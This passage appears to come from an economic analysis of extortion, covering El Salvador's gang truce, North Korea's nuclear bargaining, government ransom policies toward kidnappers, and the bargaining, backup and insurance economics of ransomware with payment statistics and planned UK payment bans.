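When Brown and colleagues simply compared places, without taking the pact into account, they got the opposite answer, with higher payments where gangs competed more. This is probably because gangs fight hardest over places with the most money to extort. Payments were also higher in municipalities with brighter lights at night, a common measure of economic development.

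The pact greatly reduced killings, one kind of waste, but increased what victims paid, so neither measure alone would show how extortion changed in 2016. The higher payments also harmed people who may have had no contact with the gangs. The distributor raised its prices without changing its deliveries, and costs for the nearest retailer rose by 12 per cent. Retail prices of medicines rose by 8 per cent, and hospital visits for chronic illnesses that can worsen when patients don't take their medicine rose by 9 per cent.

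El Salvador's central bank has estimated the direct and indirect costs of gangs at up to 16 per cent of national income. This figure isn't comparable to the piracy ratio, because it covers more than extortion and may include money that was transferred rather than lost.

El Salvador provides stronger evidence about motive than Aceh does. Extortion was the gangs' largest source of income, and drugs were a minor one, so much of a territory's value lay in the right to extort the businesses in it. When the pact made that right secure, the killing fell quickly. This suggests that gangs had committed many of the killings to win or keep territory for extortion, and that these deaths should be counted among the losses caused by extortion, along with the gangs' spending on petrol and guns. But gang members may also have fought for status or revenge, and the pact could have restrained those fights too.

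The pact should have made it more attractive to join a gang or start a new one, because each territory brought in more money at less risk. It may also have made it harder for newcomers to get in, because both gangs defended the agreed boundaries. The payment records aren't enough to establish either effect, since they list amounts and places but not the number of recruits or weapons. Testing the first effect would require tracking recruitment both where payments rose and where they didn't.

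### Weapons programmes as bargaining leverage

A government can also agree to restrain its weapons programme in return for concessions. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme, including its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and two larger reactors under construction. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two power reactors, worth several billion dollars and less suited to weapons production, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was running. It also promised to give assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea and to take steps towards normal relations.

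The freeze lasted about eight years. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The promised reactors were never finished. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Whether this was extortion depends on what North Korea would have done if nobody had been willing to pay, which can't be determined from the agreement alone. North Korea may have wanted the bomb for its own protection, in which case it resembles Coase's rancher, who would have kept his steer anyway. But if it built the programme only to be paid for stopping, it resembles Carl with his empty pen.

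*Atomic Leverage* (2017), by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, examines when a state can win concessions through nuclear latency, the technical ability to make nuclear weapons without yet having made them. Such a state has to convince others that it will build the bomb if they refuse its demands and that it won't if they agree. The threat is hard to believe if the state has too little technology, but too much makes the promise hard to believe because the state could quickly break it. Volpe therefore expects the most leverage somewhere in between.

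Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann were more sceptical about the usefulness of finished weapons. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they studied more than 200 military threats, made between 1918 and 2001, that demanded a change in another state's behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that a state can't use nuclear weapons to seize what it wants without ruining it, and that carrying out a nuclear threat would do great harm to the state that made it. In Nash's model, too, such harm makes a threat less effective, so an enormously powerful weapon may be of little use in bargaining.

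The two findings are compatible because Volpe studies payment for not building a weapon, while Sechser and Fuhrmann study demands backed by existing weapons. Together they suggest that a government interested mainly in payment should stop before building a bomb and accept a deal to give up the programme. North Korea eventually built one, which is some evidence that leverage was not its main motive. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, however, omit states that gave way before anyone openly threatened them.

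The usual rival explanation is that North Korea wanted a deterrent for its own security. It faced American forces in the South and lost its Soviet protector at the end of the Cold War, so it had reason to want one whether or not anyone would pay for it. It began building the Yongbyon reactor around 1980, long before the Agreed Framework, and kept working towards a bomb after the payments stopped. By the test used for the gang's petrol, this timing is evidence that payment wasn't the only reason for the programme.

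A government may start a weapons programme for security and keep parts of it for bargaining. North Korea could have wanted both a deterrent and concessions such as fuel oil, and secret work on uranium would have been useful both as insurance and as something to bargain away later. Scott Sagan's essay *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) adds domestic politics and national prestige to the possible motives. Separating these motives would require knowing what the leaders would have done without any prospect of concessions, which a single country's history can't show.

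Whatever the seller's motive, the sale may also influence other governments. A government that sees North Korea receive fuel for freezing its reactor learns that it might be paid to do the same. This could encourage it to build a reactor, much as easier settlement encourages arming in the militarisation model. But it may also learn that the buyer can fail to deliver, as happened with the two power reactors, and decide that it would rather have a bomb than a promise of aid.

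## Comparisons of ransom policies in kidnapping

When a ransom frees one hostage, other people may learn that kidnapping is profitable. The American and British governments have therefore announced that they make no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages, while several governments in continental Europe reportedly pay ransoms and deny it. Comparing these policies should show whether a public refusal to pay reduces kidnapping, and how much it harms existing hostages.

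### Why an announcement may not be enough

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance to refusing negotiations. In their model, as Sandler and Arce explain in *Terrorism & game theory* (2003), the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages fails. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either gives in or refuses.

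The pledge is hard to keep because the government makes it before knowing who the hostages will be. In 1974 Israel, which had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren held at Maalot. In the 1980s the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon.

A simplified version of the problem needs only a few symbols. Once the kidnappers hold somebody, giving in costs the government h and refusing costs it n, which depends on who the hostage is. Breaking its pledge costs it a further r, in lost reputation or legal penalties. It gives in if

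n > h + r.

Let p be the probability that this happens, and q the probability that an attempt to take a hostage succeeds. The kidnappers gain G from a concession, get B if the government refuses, and lose L if the attempt fails. They make the attempt if

q[pG + (1 − p)B] > (1 − q)L.

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that, in millions of dollars, h is 2, n is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, G is 2, L is 1, and B is −1 because guarding a hostage is expensive. If the government can break its pledge for free, the pledge has no effect. The government gives in 80 per cent of the time, and the kidnappers make an average profit of 0.2 per attempt. To deter them, the government must reduce p to two thirds, so breaking the pledge must cost it at least 1.33. If breaking it costs 5, the government gives in only 30 per cent of the time, and the kidnappers lose an average of 0.55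 per attempt.

Now suppose publicity makes a refused demand worth 1.5 to the kidnappers. They will attempt a kidnapping even if they are certain the government will refuse. Only protection can then stop them, by reducing the success rate below 40 per cent. Such kidnappers are more like Coase's rancher than Carl, since they would take hostages even if nobody ever paid.

Lapan and Sandler concluded that refusing to negotiate works only if terrorists believe the pledge, the government knows its costs in advance, terrorists gain only from concessions, and protection is strong enough. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. They think a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty to stop itself from giving in.

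### A policy with many exceptions

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces the American policy to the kidnappings of diplomats that began in 1969. Its original purpose was to make host countries take responsibility for getting American diplomats back, not to deter kidnappers. In March 1973 members of the group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon, answering a reporter's question, said that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and his answer became general policy. The kidnappers heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later.

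The policy covers only the American government's own actions. Other governments have still released prisoners to free Americans, and families and employers have continued to pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help when the kidnapping was in the United States. In 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families who paid. The policy therefore gives kidnappers little reason to stop if they want cash and don't care who pays it. Unknown perpetrators committed 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, and Jenkins thinks most of these perpetrators were criminal gangs seeking money.

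The early cases in South America support the idea that concessions invite more demands. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador the following year. In Argentina the government refused to make concessions, so the guerrillas turned to companies, much as the shutters sent the gang next door. Their ransom demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, a sum that the Argentine groups could exceed with a single kidnapping.

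But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, whose government refused demands, and by the mid-1970s they had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline to the destruction of the groups, often by brutal means, rather than to any ransom policy. He adds that kidnapping is uncommon in the United States, even though families there routinely pay domestic kidnappers, because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In the model, a kidnapper who expects to be arrested after collecting the ransom has a very small G, whatever the family pays.

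### Studies that point in opposite directions

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest statistical evidence for refusing concessions. It models the frequency of kidnappings, allowing the underlying rate to change at certain dates, in three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. France, Germany, Italy and several others belong to both of the last two groups. Between 2001 and 2013, concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group. The estimates for 1978 to 2013 were lower, at 26 to 57 per cent.

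Brandt and colleagues argue that more Americans and Britons would have been kidnapped if their governments had paid, not that refusal keeps them safe. Refusing and paying countries also differ less than their policies suggest. Jenkins reports that, by the study's count, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7 per cent of cases with American hostages after 2001 and in 23.8 per cent of cases with hostages from the ten paying countries.

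An earlier working paper, *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011), compared places and years instead of the victims' nationalities. It used data on 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries and territories between 1978 and 2005. About a third of the cases involved negotiation, and in about a sixth of all cases the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted. Hostage-taking was more common where a larger share of cases led to negotiation. The estimates imply that negotiating in ten more of every hundred cases raises a combined count of incidents, deaths and hostages by about 10 per cent.

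Arin and colleagues infer that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones, because a 1 per cent rise in the negotiation rate has about twice the effect of a 1 per cent rise in the success rate. But negotiations are about twice as common as successes, so a 1 per cent rise adds about twice as many cases, and the effects per additional case are nearly equal. A regression that includes both rates supports their view better, because success no longer makes a clear difference in it. They found no sign that terrorists who were refused switched to bombing. When they examined three countries month by month, however, more negotiation was followed by more hostage-taking in Iraq and Lebanon and by less in Colombia.

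By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, found no clear sign that refusing to pay deters kidnapping. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage abroad between 2001 and 2016. Americans, whose government refuses to pay ransoms, were the largest group, and citizens of countries that pay did not seem to be kidnapped unusually often.

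| Nationality | Hostages | Murdered by their captors | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 per cent of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. The difference was greatest in Syria, where ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

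A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center matches New America's findings on both points. According to Jenkins, it found that nationality had little influence on whom jihadists kidnapped but strongly influenced what happened to the hostages. The jihadists executed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners.

### How the studies can all be partly right

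Terrorists kidnapped about eight Americans a year between 1970 and 2016, with annual totals from one to 19. If kidnappings happened independently at a steady average of eight a year, chance alone would often produce years with five or 11. Clearly detecting a policy that cut the average from eight to six would take roughly 14 years of data before the change and 14 after it. Over that time, wars would start and end and terrorist groups would form and disband, which could also change the number of kidnappings.

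It is also hard to know who paid. When al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014, after the government of Qatar had negotiated for him, everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom. Secret payments make paying countries look more like refusing ones in the data, which hides part of any difference between them. Kidnappers may know more about these payments than researchers do, but some have mistaken a rescue or an escape for a disguised deal.

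Comparing nationalities can miss the effect of refusing ransoms if kidnappers don't know where their victims come from. Suppose one in five of the foreigners they seize is American and brings in nothing, and the rest bring in $2 million each. An average hostage is then worth $1.6 million. If the United States began to pay as well, the average would rise to $2 million, and kidnappers would take more people of every nationality. A researcher who compared nationalities would find no difference between Americans and others, as New America did, even though the American policy was reducing kidnapping. The policy would leave only American hostages without a ransom, but it would protect foreigners of every nationality from kidnapping.

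New America's figures are weak evidence that refusal fails to deter kidnappers in general. They are better evidence that refusal doesn't protect a country's own citizens, although even this requires some idea of how many Americans, Britons and French people were within the kidnappers' reach. Brandt and colleagues found that concessions by a group of countries led to more kidnappings of that group's own citizens, which requires kidnappers to recognise nationality or to work where one nationality is common. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find. France and its neighbours may therefore have paid more because their citizens were in more danger, even if paying also increased that danger.

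On present evidence, paying ransoms probably encourages some further kidnapping. The studies don't establish that a government can protect its citizens by announcing that it won't pay.

### What refusal costs the hostages

Even if Brandt and colleagues are right, refusing may not save hostages' lives. Their highest estimate is that concessions lead to 87 per cent more kidnappings, so a country that would suffer 100 kidnappings if it made concessions would suffer about 53 if it refused. At the murder rates in the table, about four of the 100 hostages would be murdered, compared with nearly ten of the 53 at the American rate or about five at the British rate. On this estimate, refusal reduces the number of murdered hostages only if it raises each hostage's risk of being murdered by less than 87 per cent.

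This calculation probably overstates the harm of refusing, because not all of the American death rate is due to American policy. Jenkins points out that jihadists were at war with the United States and wanted revenge. ISIS and the groups it grew out of held 15 of the American hostages and murdered 13 of them. Paying ransoms would also not have saved everyone. In Selten's game, a demand far beyond what the family can pay makes a killing more likely, and the captors of the American journalist James Foley reportedly asked for 100 million euros. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues that governments should pay, takes this demand as a sign that money was not the captors' main aim.

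French policy changed in 2010, which allows a before-and-after comparison. After a failed raid to free the aid worker Michel Germaneau that year, President Sarkozy decided to pay less often and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that raid. But some of those hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, and France still paid in some cases, so refused ransoms can't explain all the deaths. Rescue is dangerous whatever the policy on payment. One in five attempts to free hostages from jihadists ended in the hostage's death. In Yemen in 2014, the South African Pierre Korkie died during an American raid hours before his captors were due to release him for $200,000.

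The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins suggests expressing a ransom as the number of rifles it would buy, so that the comparison includes the unknown people those rifles may kill. How much this matters depends on the group. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017) put ransoms at no more than 4 per cent of ISIS's income in 2014, when it controlled territory it could tax, whereas al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen relied heavily on them.

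### Italy freezes the family's money

A government that refuses to pay a ransom is usually deciding about somebody else's relative, but a parent may fear losing a child more than any penalty a court could impose, so a fine would not change the parent's decision. In 1991 Italy instead tried to make payment impossible. After a kidnapping for ransom, a court had to freeze the property of the victim, the victim's spouse and any relatives living with them, and it could also freeze the property of other people who might pay. The law also banned insurance against ransoms. Like the English law against paying tribute to pirates, it was meant to prevent attackers from gaining anything from their victims.

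Kidnapping for ransom in Italy peaked in the late 1970s, with more than 70 cases in 1977. It had already fallen a long way before the 1991 law on freezing families' assets, and it became rare during the 1990s. Comparing the years before and after the law is difficult because some prosecutors had been freezing assets since the 1970s. The same law gave protection and lighter sentences to criminals who informed on their associates. Police had also stepped up their searches in the mountains of Calabria, where gangs hid many of their hostages, and the Calabrian mafia was finding cocaine a better business. Any of these changes could have reduced kidnapping without the freeze.

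Families also got round the law. Kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for almost eight months in 1997 and 1998 and cut off parts of his ears. A police officer died in a failed attempt to trap them, and they released Soffiantini only after his family had paid a ransom reported at 5 billion lire. Farouk Kassam, a seven-year-old boy, came home in 1992 after nearly six months in captivity in Sardinia. Officials denied that anyone had paid, but a former bandit who had acted as a go-between said that somebody had.

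The law allowed courts to approve payments as part of a police operation. This was humane and helped catch kidnappers, but kidnappers learned from it that the freeze had exceptions. A family with rich friends could also borrow abroad if the authorities didn't find out in time. That gave relatives a reason not to report the crime, so the official count may exaggerate the fall in kidnappings. Unreported cases can't account for most of the fall, because a well-known family can hardly hide a disappearance that lasts for months.

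Jenkins concludes that bans on ransom payments in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. This may be too harsh on Italy's law, since nobody knows how many kidnappings there would have been without it, but kidnappings had been falling for a long time before it passed, so there is little reason to credit it with the decline. He also warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and make criminals of victims' families, whom few prosecutors would want to charge. Governments considering bans on ransomware payments face a similar problem with firms.

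### Paying slowly and paying little

If families will pay ransoms regardless of the law, a government or an insurer can still try to influence how much they pay. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers, most of them connected with the Lloyd's market in London, keep ransoms low and get most hostages home alive. Specialist firms advise the family or employer on how to negotiate. The insurer normally repays the ransom only afterwards, so the family has to raise the cash itself. The policy must remain secret because a kidnapper who knew of it would ask for more.

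The adviser's main task is to convince the kidnappers that they have got all they can. Suppose a family offers $50,000, then raises the offer by $25,000, then by $12,500, and goes on halving each increase. The kidnappers can see that the total will never go above $100,000, and they have to feed and guard the hostage every day they wait. A family that jumped from $50,000 to $300,000 in the first week would suggest that it could pay much more.

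Paying too much also harms later victims. Suppose one family pays an extra $400,000 to end its ordeal sooner, and the news raises each later ransom by $40,000. The family won't have to pay those later ransoms, but an insurer that expects to cover 20 of them stands to lose another $800,000, so it has a reason to insist on patience. In this respect, insurers solve the kind of coordination problem that kept the shopkeepers on the gang's street from sharing a watchman.

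By the 1990s this had become a routine business. Jenkins, who worked for the security firm Kroll, recalls that its team responded to a kidnapping about once every two weeks and at one point was advising on nine negotiations at once.

Disciplined payment doesn't remove the incentive to kidnap. A gang that spends $60,000 on a kidnapping and collects $100,000 will do it again, but it would stop if it were sure that nobody would pay. Insurers also don't deserve all the credit for the good survival record of insured hostages, because gangs that kidnap for money have reason to return their hostages whoever is negotiating. The discipline can also fail, as when Somali pirates' ransoms rose even though shipping is heavily insured. This may be because shipowners lose money every day a ship lies idle and so don't want to bargain for months.

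A government that pays millions for a hostage does more damage to this system, since kidnappers who have heard of such a payment will not believe a family that offers $100,000. Insurers can't easily take over these cases, because many countries forbid payments to terrorists. A British law passed in 2015 forbids insurers to reimburse ransoms that they know or have reason to suspect went to terrorists, but it does not prohibit the sale of kidnap insurance, contrary to what Jenkins writes. A gang that wants an insured ransom therefore has a reason to avoid being taken for a terrorist group. Victims of terrorists have to negotiate without an insurer, and their captors may value the publicity of a killing more than the money.

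## Ransomware models and payment records

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

Ransomware leaves better records than most extortion. Victims usually pay in bitcoin, whose transactions anyone can inspect, and gangs publish the names of victims who refuse. Investigators can also see how long an attacker spent inside a network and whether the victim had backups.

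The gang's threat to leave the files locked is easy to believe, because the gang only has to do nothing, but its promise to unlock them is harder to believe. In the model in *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), restoring the files costs the attacker slightly more than deleting them. An attacker with no reputation to protect therefore deletes them even after being paid, and a victim who foresees this doesn't pay. Paying makes sense only if the attacker expects to gain more from being trusted by later victims than it costs to restore the files.

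Ransomware gangs have often broken their promises to victims who paid. In 2024 the American company Change Healthcare paid $22 million to a gang that then disappeared without paying its partner in the attack, and a second gang soon threatened to publish the same data. A binding contract could assure the victim that payment will work and make the attacker's threat credible. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which one automatic contract could release the victim after payment and punish a refusal.

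### Why a gang expects refusals

A gang that can't tell how much each victim would pay has to charge them all the same ransom. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, show that the most profitable ransom is often one that most victims won't pay.

Suppose a gang locks the files of 100 people, who value them at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $1,000. If the ransom is $300, 70 people pay and the gang collects $21,000. If it is $500, 50 people pay and the gang collects $25,000, the most that any single price can raise. The other 50 lose files worth an average of $250, a total loss of $12,500. The gang expected these refusals when it chose the price, so they don't result from anyone's miscalculation.

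If the gang knew what each person's files were worth, it could charge each of them just under that amount. Everyone would pay, nobody would lose any files, and the gang would collect nearly $50,000. But with twice the income, it would have more reason to attack.

To estimate real demand, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues surveyed 149 people at the University of Kent. On average, respondents would pay at most £276 to recover their files but wanted £547 in compensation for losing them. Based on the compensation answers, the most profitable single ransom was about £950. Only about one victim in ten would pay it, but it would bring in £99 averaged over all victims, compared with about £60 for a ransom of £150. The sample was small and the questions were hypothetical, so the exact price is unreliable.

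A gang that always has more victims to come gains from being known never to haggle. In the example, it could collect another $6,250 by offering a second price of $250 to the 50 people who refused. But if later victims hear about the discount, they will wait for it, and the gang would then collect $250 from 75 people, or $18,750, instead of $25,000.

Not all gangs behaved this way. When an employee of the security company F-Secure posed as a victim and said the price was too high, Cerber's operators offered no discount, while CryptoMix's cut their price from $1,900 to $635. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues expected Cerber's approach to prevail. But gangs that attack large organisations do bargain, because each case involves so much money.

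### What attackers invest before the demand

Attacking a large organisation requires preparation. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2019 ransomware had been inside a network for an average of 43 days before anyone detected it. Attackers use the time to gain control of more of the network, including the backups if they can.

One ransomware model adapts Selten's kidnapping game so that an attacker angered by a low offer leaves the files locked, where Selten's kidnapper would kill the hostage. Before making the demand, the attacker can spend money to make his decryption software more reliable and to estimate what the data is worth to the victim.

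In the model, the attacker's best strategy for data worth $1 million is to spend $91,000 on making the software reliable and $104,000 on estimating the data's value. The software then works 82 per cent of the time, and the victim will pay up to $675,000. An attacker who values the data correctly demands that amount and gets it. If he overestimates its value by 20 per cent, he demands $810,000, the victim still offers $675,000, and the attacker refuses the offer 57 per cent of the time.

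Such mistakes limit how aggressive the attacker should be. If he is twice as quick to take offence, the victim will offer up to $741,000, but his average profit falls from $304,000 to $284,000 because more negotiations break down.

We can calculate the waste from the model's formulas. With the best strategy, about one negotiation in five breaks down. Including cases where the software fails, the victim loses the data about 34 per cent of the time, for an average loss of $344,000. The attacker also spends $195,000 on preparation, so about $540,000 is wasted for an average ransom of about $500,000. The exact ratio depends on assumed costs, and the waste figure excludes the victim's downtime and the cost of breaking in.

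Ryan and colleagues omit the cost of breaking in because the attacker has already paid it when the bargaining starts, so it can't affect the ransom. But it does affect how many people take up ransomware. In this way it is like the price of Sam's device. Their model covers only what happens after the break-in, which corresponds to what happens after Sam has bought the device.

### Losses that grow during the talks

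A firm that can't use its computers loses money every day, and Zhang and colleagues write that these losses often far exceed the ransom. In their model, the loss therefore grows while the two sides exchange offers.

Suppose a firm will lose $100,000 a day for 20 days if it never recovers its files. At the start it would pay up to $2 million to get them back immediately. After five days it has already lost $500,000, so it would pay at most $1.5 million. If the attacker is willing to bargain indefinitely and would take almost any sum, and both sides know all this, they settle at once for about $1 million.

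In practice neither side knows the other's limit, so they spend days finding out. Each day costs the firm $100,000 and earns the attacker nothing. Zhang and colleagues propose a cryptographic program in which each side secretly enters its limit and the program quickly sets a ransom. The victim would on average pay half of her limit when the two sides can agree.

This could greatly reduce the harm done by a single attack, but it would also make attacking less risky, just as talks made arming less risky in the model by Meirowitz and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues leave out the attacker's decision to attack and the victim's decision to make backups, so their model can't show whether the program would reduce total harm.

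### Why firms make too few backups

A firm with a recent copy of its files has little reason to pay a ransom for the originals. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, show that firms deciding separately may make too few backups to discourage attacks, even when they would all gain if everyone made more.

Suppose there are 100 firms and each backup costs $800. A firm that makes b backups a month expects to lose $5,000/b to ordinary accidents. If it is infected and refuses to pay the ransom, it loses another $5,000/b of data, so it will pay at most that much. Every infection also causes $10,000 of downtime, whether or not the firm pays.

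A firm that considers only accidents makes 2.5 backups a month. The table compares this with three a month, using the paper's figures for the cost of attacking, in thousands of dollars:

| Per firm, per month | 2.5 backups | 3 backups |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of backups | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Expected loss from accidents | $2,000 | $1,667 |
| Highest ransom it would pay | $2,000 | $1,667 |
| Chance of infection | 29% | 0% |
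| Expected ransom and downtime | $3,515 | $0 |
| Total expected cost | $7,515 | $4,067 |

With 2.5 backups, the gang collects about $58,600 a month and spends $51,400. With three, the ransoms wouldn't cover its costs, so it gives up. The extra backups cost each firm $67 a month, after allowing for fewer accidental losses, and save it more than $3,500.

The firms still don't make enough backups to deter the gang. If the other 99 each make three a month, one firm can go back to 2.5 and save $67 without bringing the gang back, but if enough firms do this, the gang returns. Even firms that allow for the risk of ransomware make at most about 2.8 backups a month, and deterring the gang takes about 2.9.

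Laszka and colleagues also consider people's tendency to neglect future losses, which the example leaves out. This tendency reduces backups further, but firms that give full weight to future losses still make too few. The result depends on the price of backups. If backups are cheap enough, firms make enough of them to deter the gang without trying to. If backups are very expensive, deterrence isn't worth the cost even to all the firms together.

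More backups in one industry may help or harm other industries. If the gang has to charge everyone the same ransom, each firm with good backups lowers the ransom for the rest. But if it can choose between hospitals and universities, for example, it concentrates on whichever will pay more, so in the model universities become better off when hospitals have more to lose.

### What the payment records show

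The best official figures on payments come from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which collects reports that banks and other financial firms must file. The FBI counts complaints from victims. Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain tracing to police forces and financial firms, adds up payments to addresses it has linked to gangs.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reported to FinCEN | $1.1 billion | $734 million |
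| Incidents in those reports | 1,512 | 1,476 |
| Median payment in those reports | $175,000 | $155,000 |
| Ransomware complaints to the FBI | 2,825 | 3,156 |
| Payments traced by Chainalysis | $1.25 billion | $892 million |

Payments fell by about 30 per cent on both measures, but the number of incidents hardly changed and complaints rose. Total payments fell again in 2025, to about $820 million, and fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, the lowest share on record, according to Chainalysis figures in Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). The second fall is less certain than the first because Chainalysis may raise the 2025 figure, as it did its original 2024 total of $814 million after identifying more of the gangs' addresses.

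Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs for victims, reported a longer decline. Among its clients, the share who paid fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 25 per cent at the end of 2024 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Victims who never consider paying are less likely to hire a negotiator, so Coveware's clients may not be typical.

Estimates of the typical payment differ even more. A survey by Sophos, which sells security software, put the median at $2 million in 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is about 13 times the median in the reports to FinCEN. Chainalysis, which also traces payments by small victims, put the median at less than $13,000 in 2024 and nearly $60,000 in 2025.

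The falling payment rate has reduced the gangs' income, but there is little sign that it has reduced attacks. Chainalysis reported about 50 per cent more victims on the gangs' own lists in 2025 than in 2024. These lists are a poor measure of attacks, because gangs sometimes invent victims and usually leave out those who pay quickly. If the share of victims who pay fell from 35 to 28 per cent, the lists would grow by 11 per cent even with no increase in attacks. That would not explain a 50 per cent rise unless the gangs also made many more false claims.

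One possible reason lower income hasn't driven gangs out is that attacks have become cheaper. Developers now lease ransomware to other criminals, which Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* says lowers the barriers to entry. In the backup example, this would mean that the gang's costs fell along with the ransoms.

The rise in Chainalysis's median suggests that gangs have also turned to victims who can pay more, though the typical payment in the reports to FinCEN fell slightly in 2024. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) strongly agreed that the victim's finances, backups and insurance limit the ransom more than the attacker's skill does. They therefore expected AI to raise ransoms only modestly for firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. If they are right, a gang that wants larger ransoms has to find richer victims.

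### When backups don't help

Better backups give ransomware gangs a reason to threaten to publish stolen files, because a backup lets the victim restore the files but doesn't keep them secret. Li and Liao (2021) conclude that neither backups nor a policy of never paying works well against gangs that can also sell the data. They add that selling data may not always make ransomware more profitable, because victims are less willing to pay if they doubt that the gang will keep its word.

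Like the investigator who could sell his story to a newspaper, a gang with a buyer for the data has a reason to steal it even from a victim who will never pay.

A gang that threatens only to publish stolen data can't prove that it has deleted its copy after a victim pays. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. Among Coveware's clients whose data had been stolen but not locked, 19 per cent paid in the third quarter of 2025, slightly below the rate for all its clients.

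*Ransomware Economics* (Tom Meurs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 481 attacks reported to the Dutch police or to a company that helps victims recover. Victims with usable backups were far less likely to pay. Data theft made no difference to how often victims paid, but those who paid after a theft paid 5.5 times as much as those who paid when no data was stolen. The theft may not explain the whole difference, because gangs may steal data mainly from victims who have more to lose.

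### Insurance pays for defence and for ransoms

Many insurers require firms to keep backups and secure their logins before selling them cover, and may pay for a negotiator and for restoring systems. This helps firms cope with the effects of refusing a ransom demand, but many policies also reimburse the ransom, which makes it easier to give in.

Suppose paying a ransom of $500,000 would save a firm $400,000 of disruption. An uninsured firm would refuse. If an insurer covers the ransom but not the disruption, the firm wants to pay. If the insurer covers both, it has the same reason to refuse as an uninsured firm, and it may also consider how paying would affect its other clients. Insurance is therefore most likely to encourage attacks when it covers only the ransom.

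In the Dutch data, insured victims didn't pay more often than uninsured ones, but their ransoms were 2.8 times as large. Attackers may ask for more when they know a victim is insured. The operators of HardBit, a strain that appeared in 2022, asked victims to reveal the terms of their insurance so that they could demand a sum the insurer would cover. Alternatively, firms with more valuable data may be more likely both to buy insurance and to pay large ransoms. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations.

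Theory also hasn't settled whether insured firms attract larger demands. *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance*, by Yin, Sarabi and Liu, models how a firm divides its spending between keeping attackers out and making backups, and how it deals with an insurer. But in the part with the insurer, the attacker doesn't react to the firm's choices, so the model can't answer this question. Kidnap insurers try to prevent larger demands by keeping policies secret, which is harder when the attacker is already reading the firm's files.

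### Payment bans and reporting duties

Britain plans to ban public bodies from paying ransoms. The government began consulting on the ban in January 2025, and 72 per cent of respondents supported it, though only 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks, according to Mondaq.

On 3 December 2026, the UK government said it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*). The ban isn't yet law. The government intends to include it in a National Security Bill but has given no timetable (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*).

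Other companies would remain free to pay. Medium and large firms would have to report an attack within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. The announcement didn't repeat a July 2025 proposal that firms notify the government before paying.

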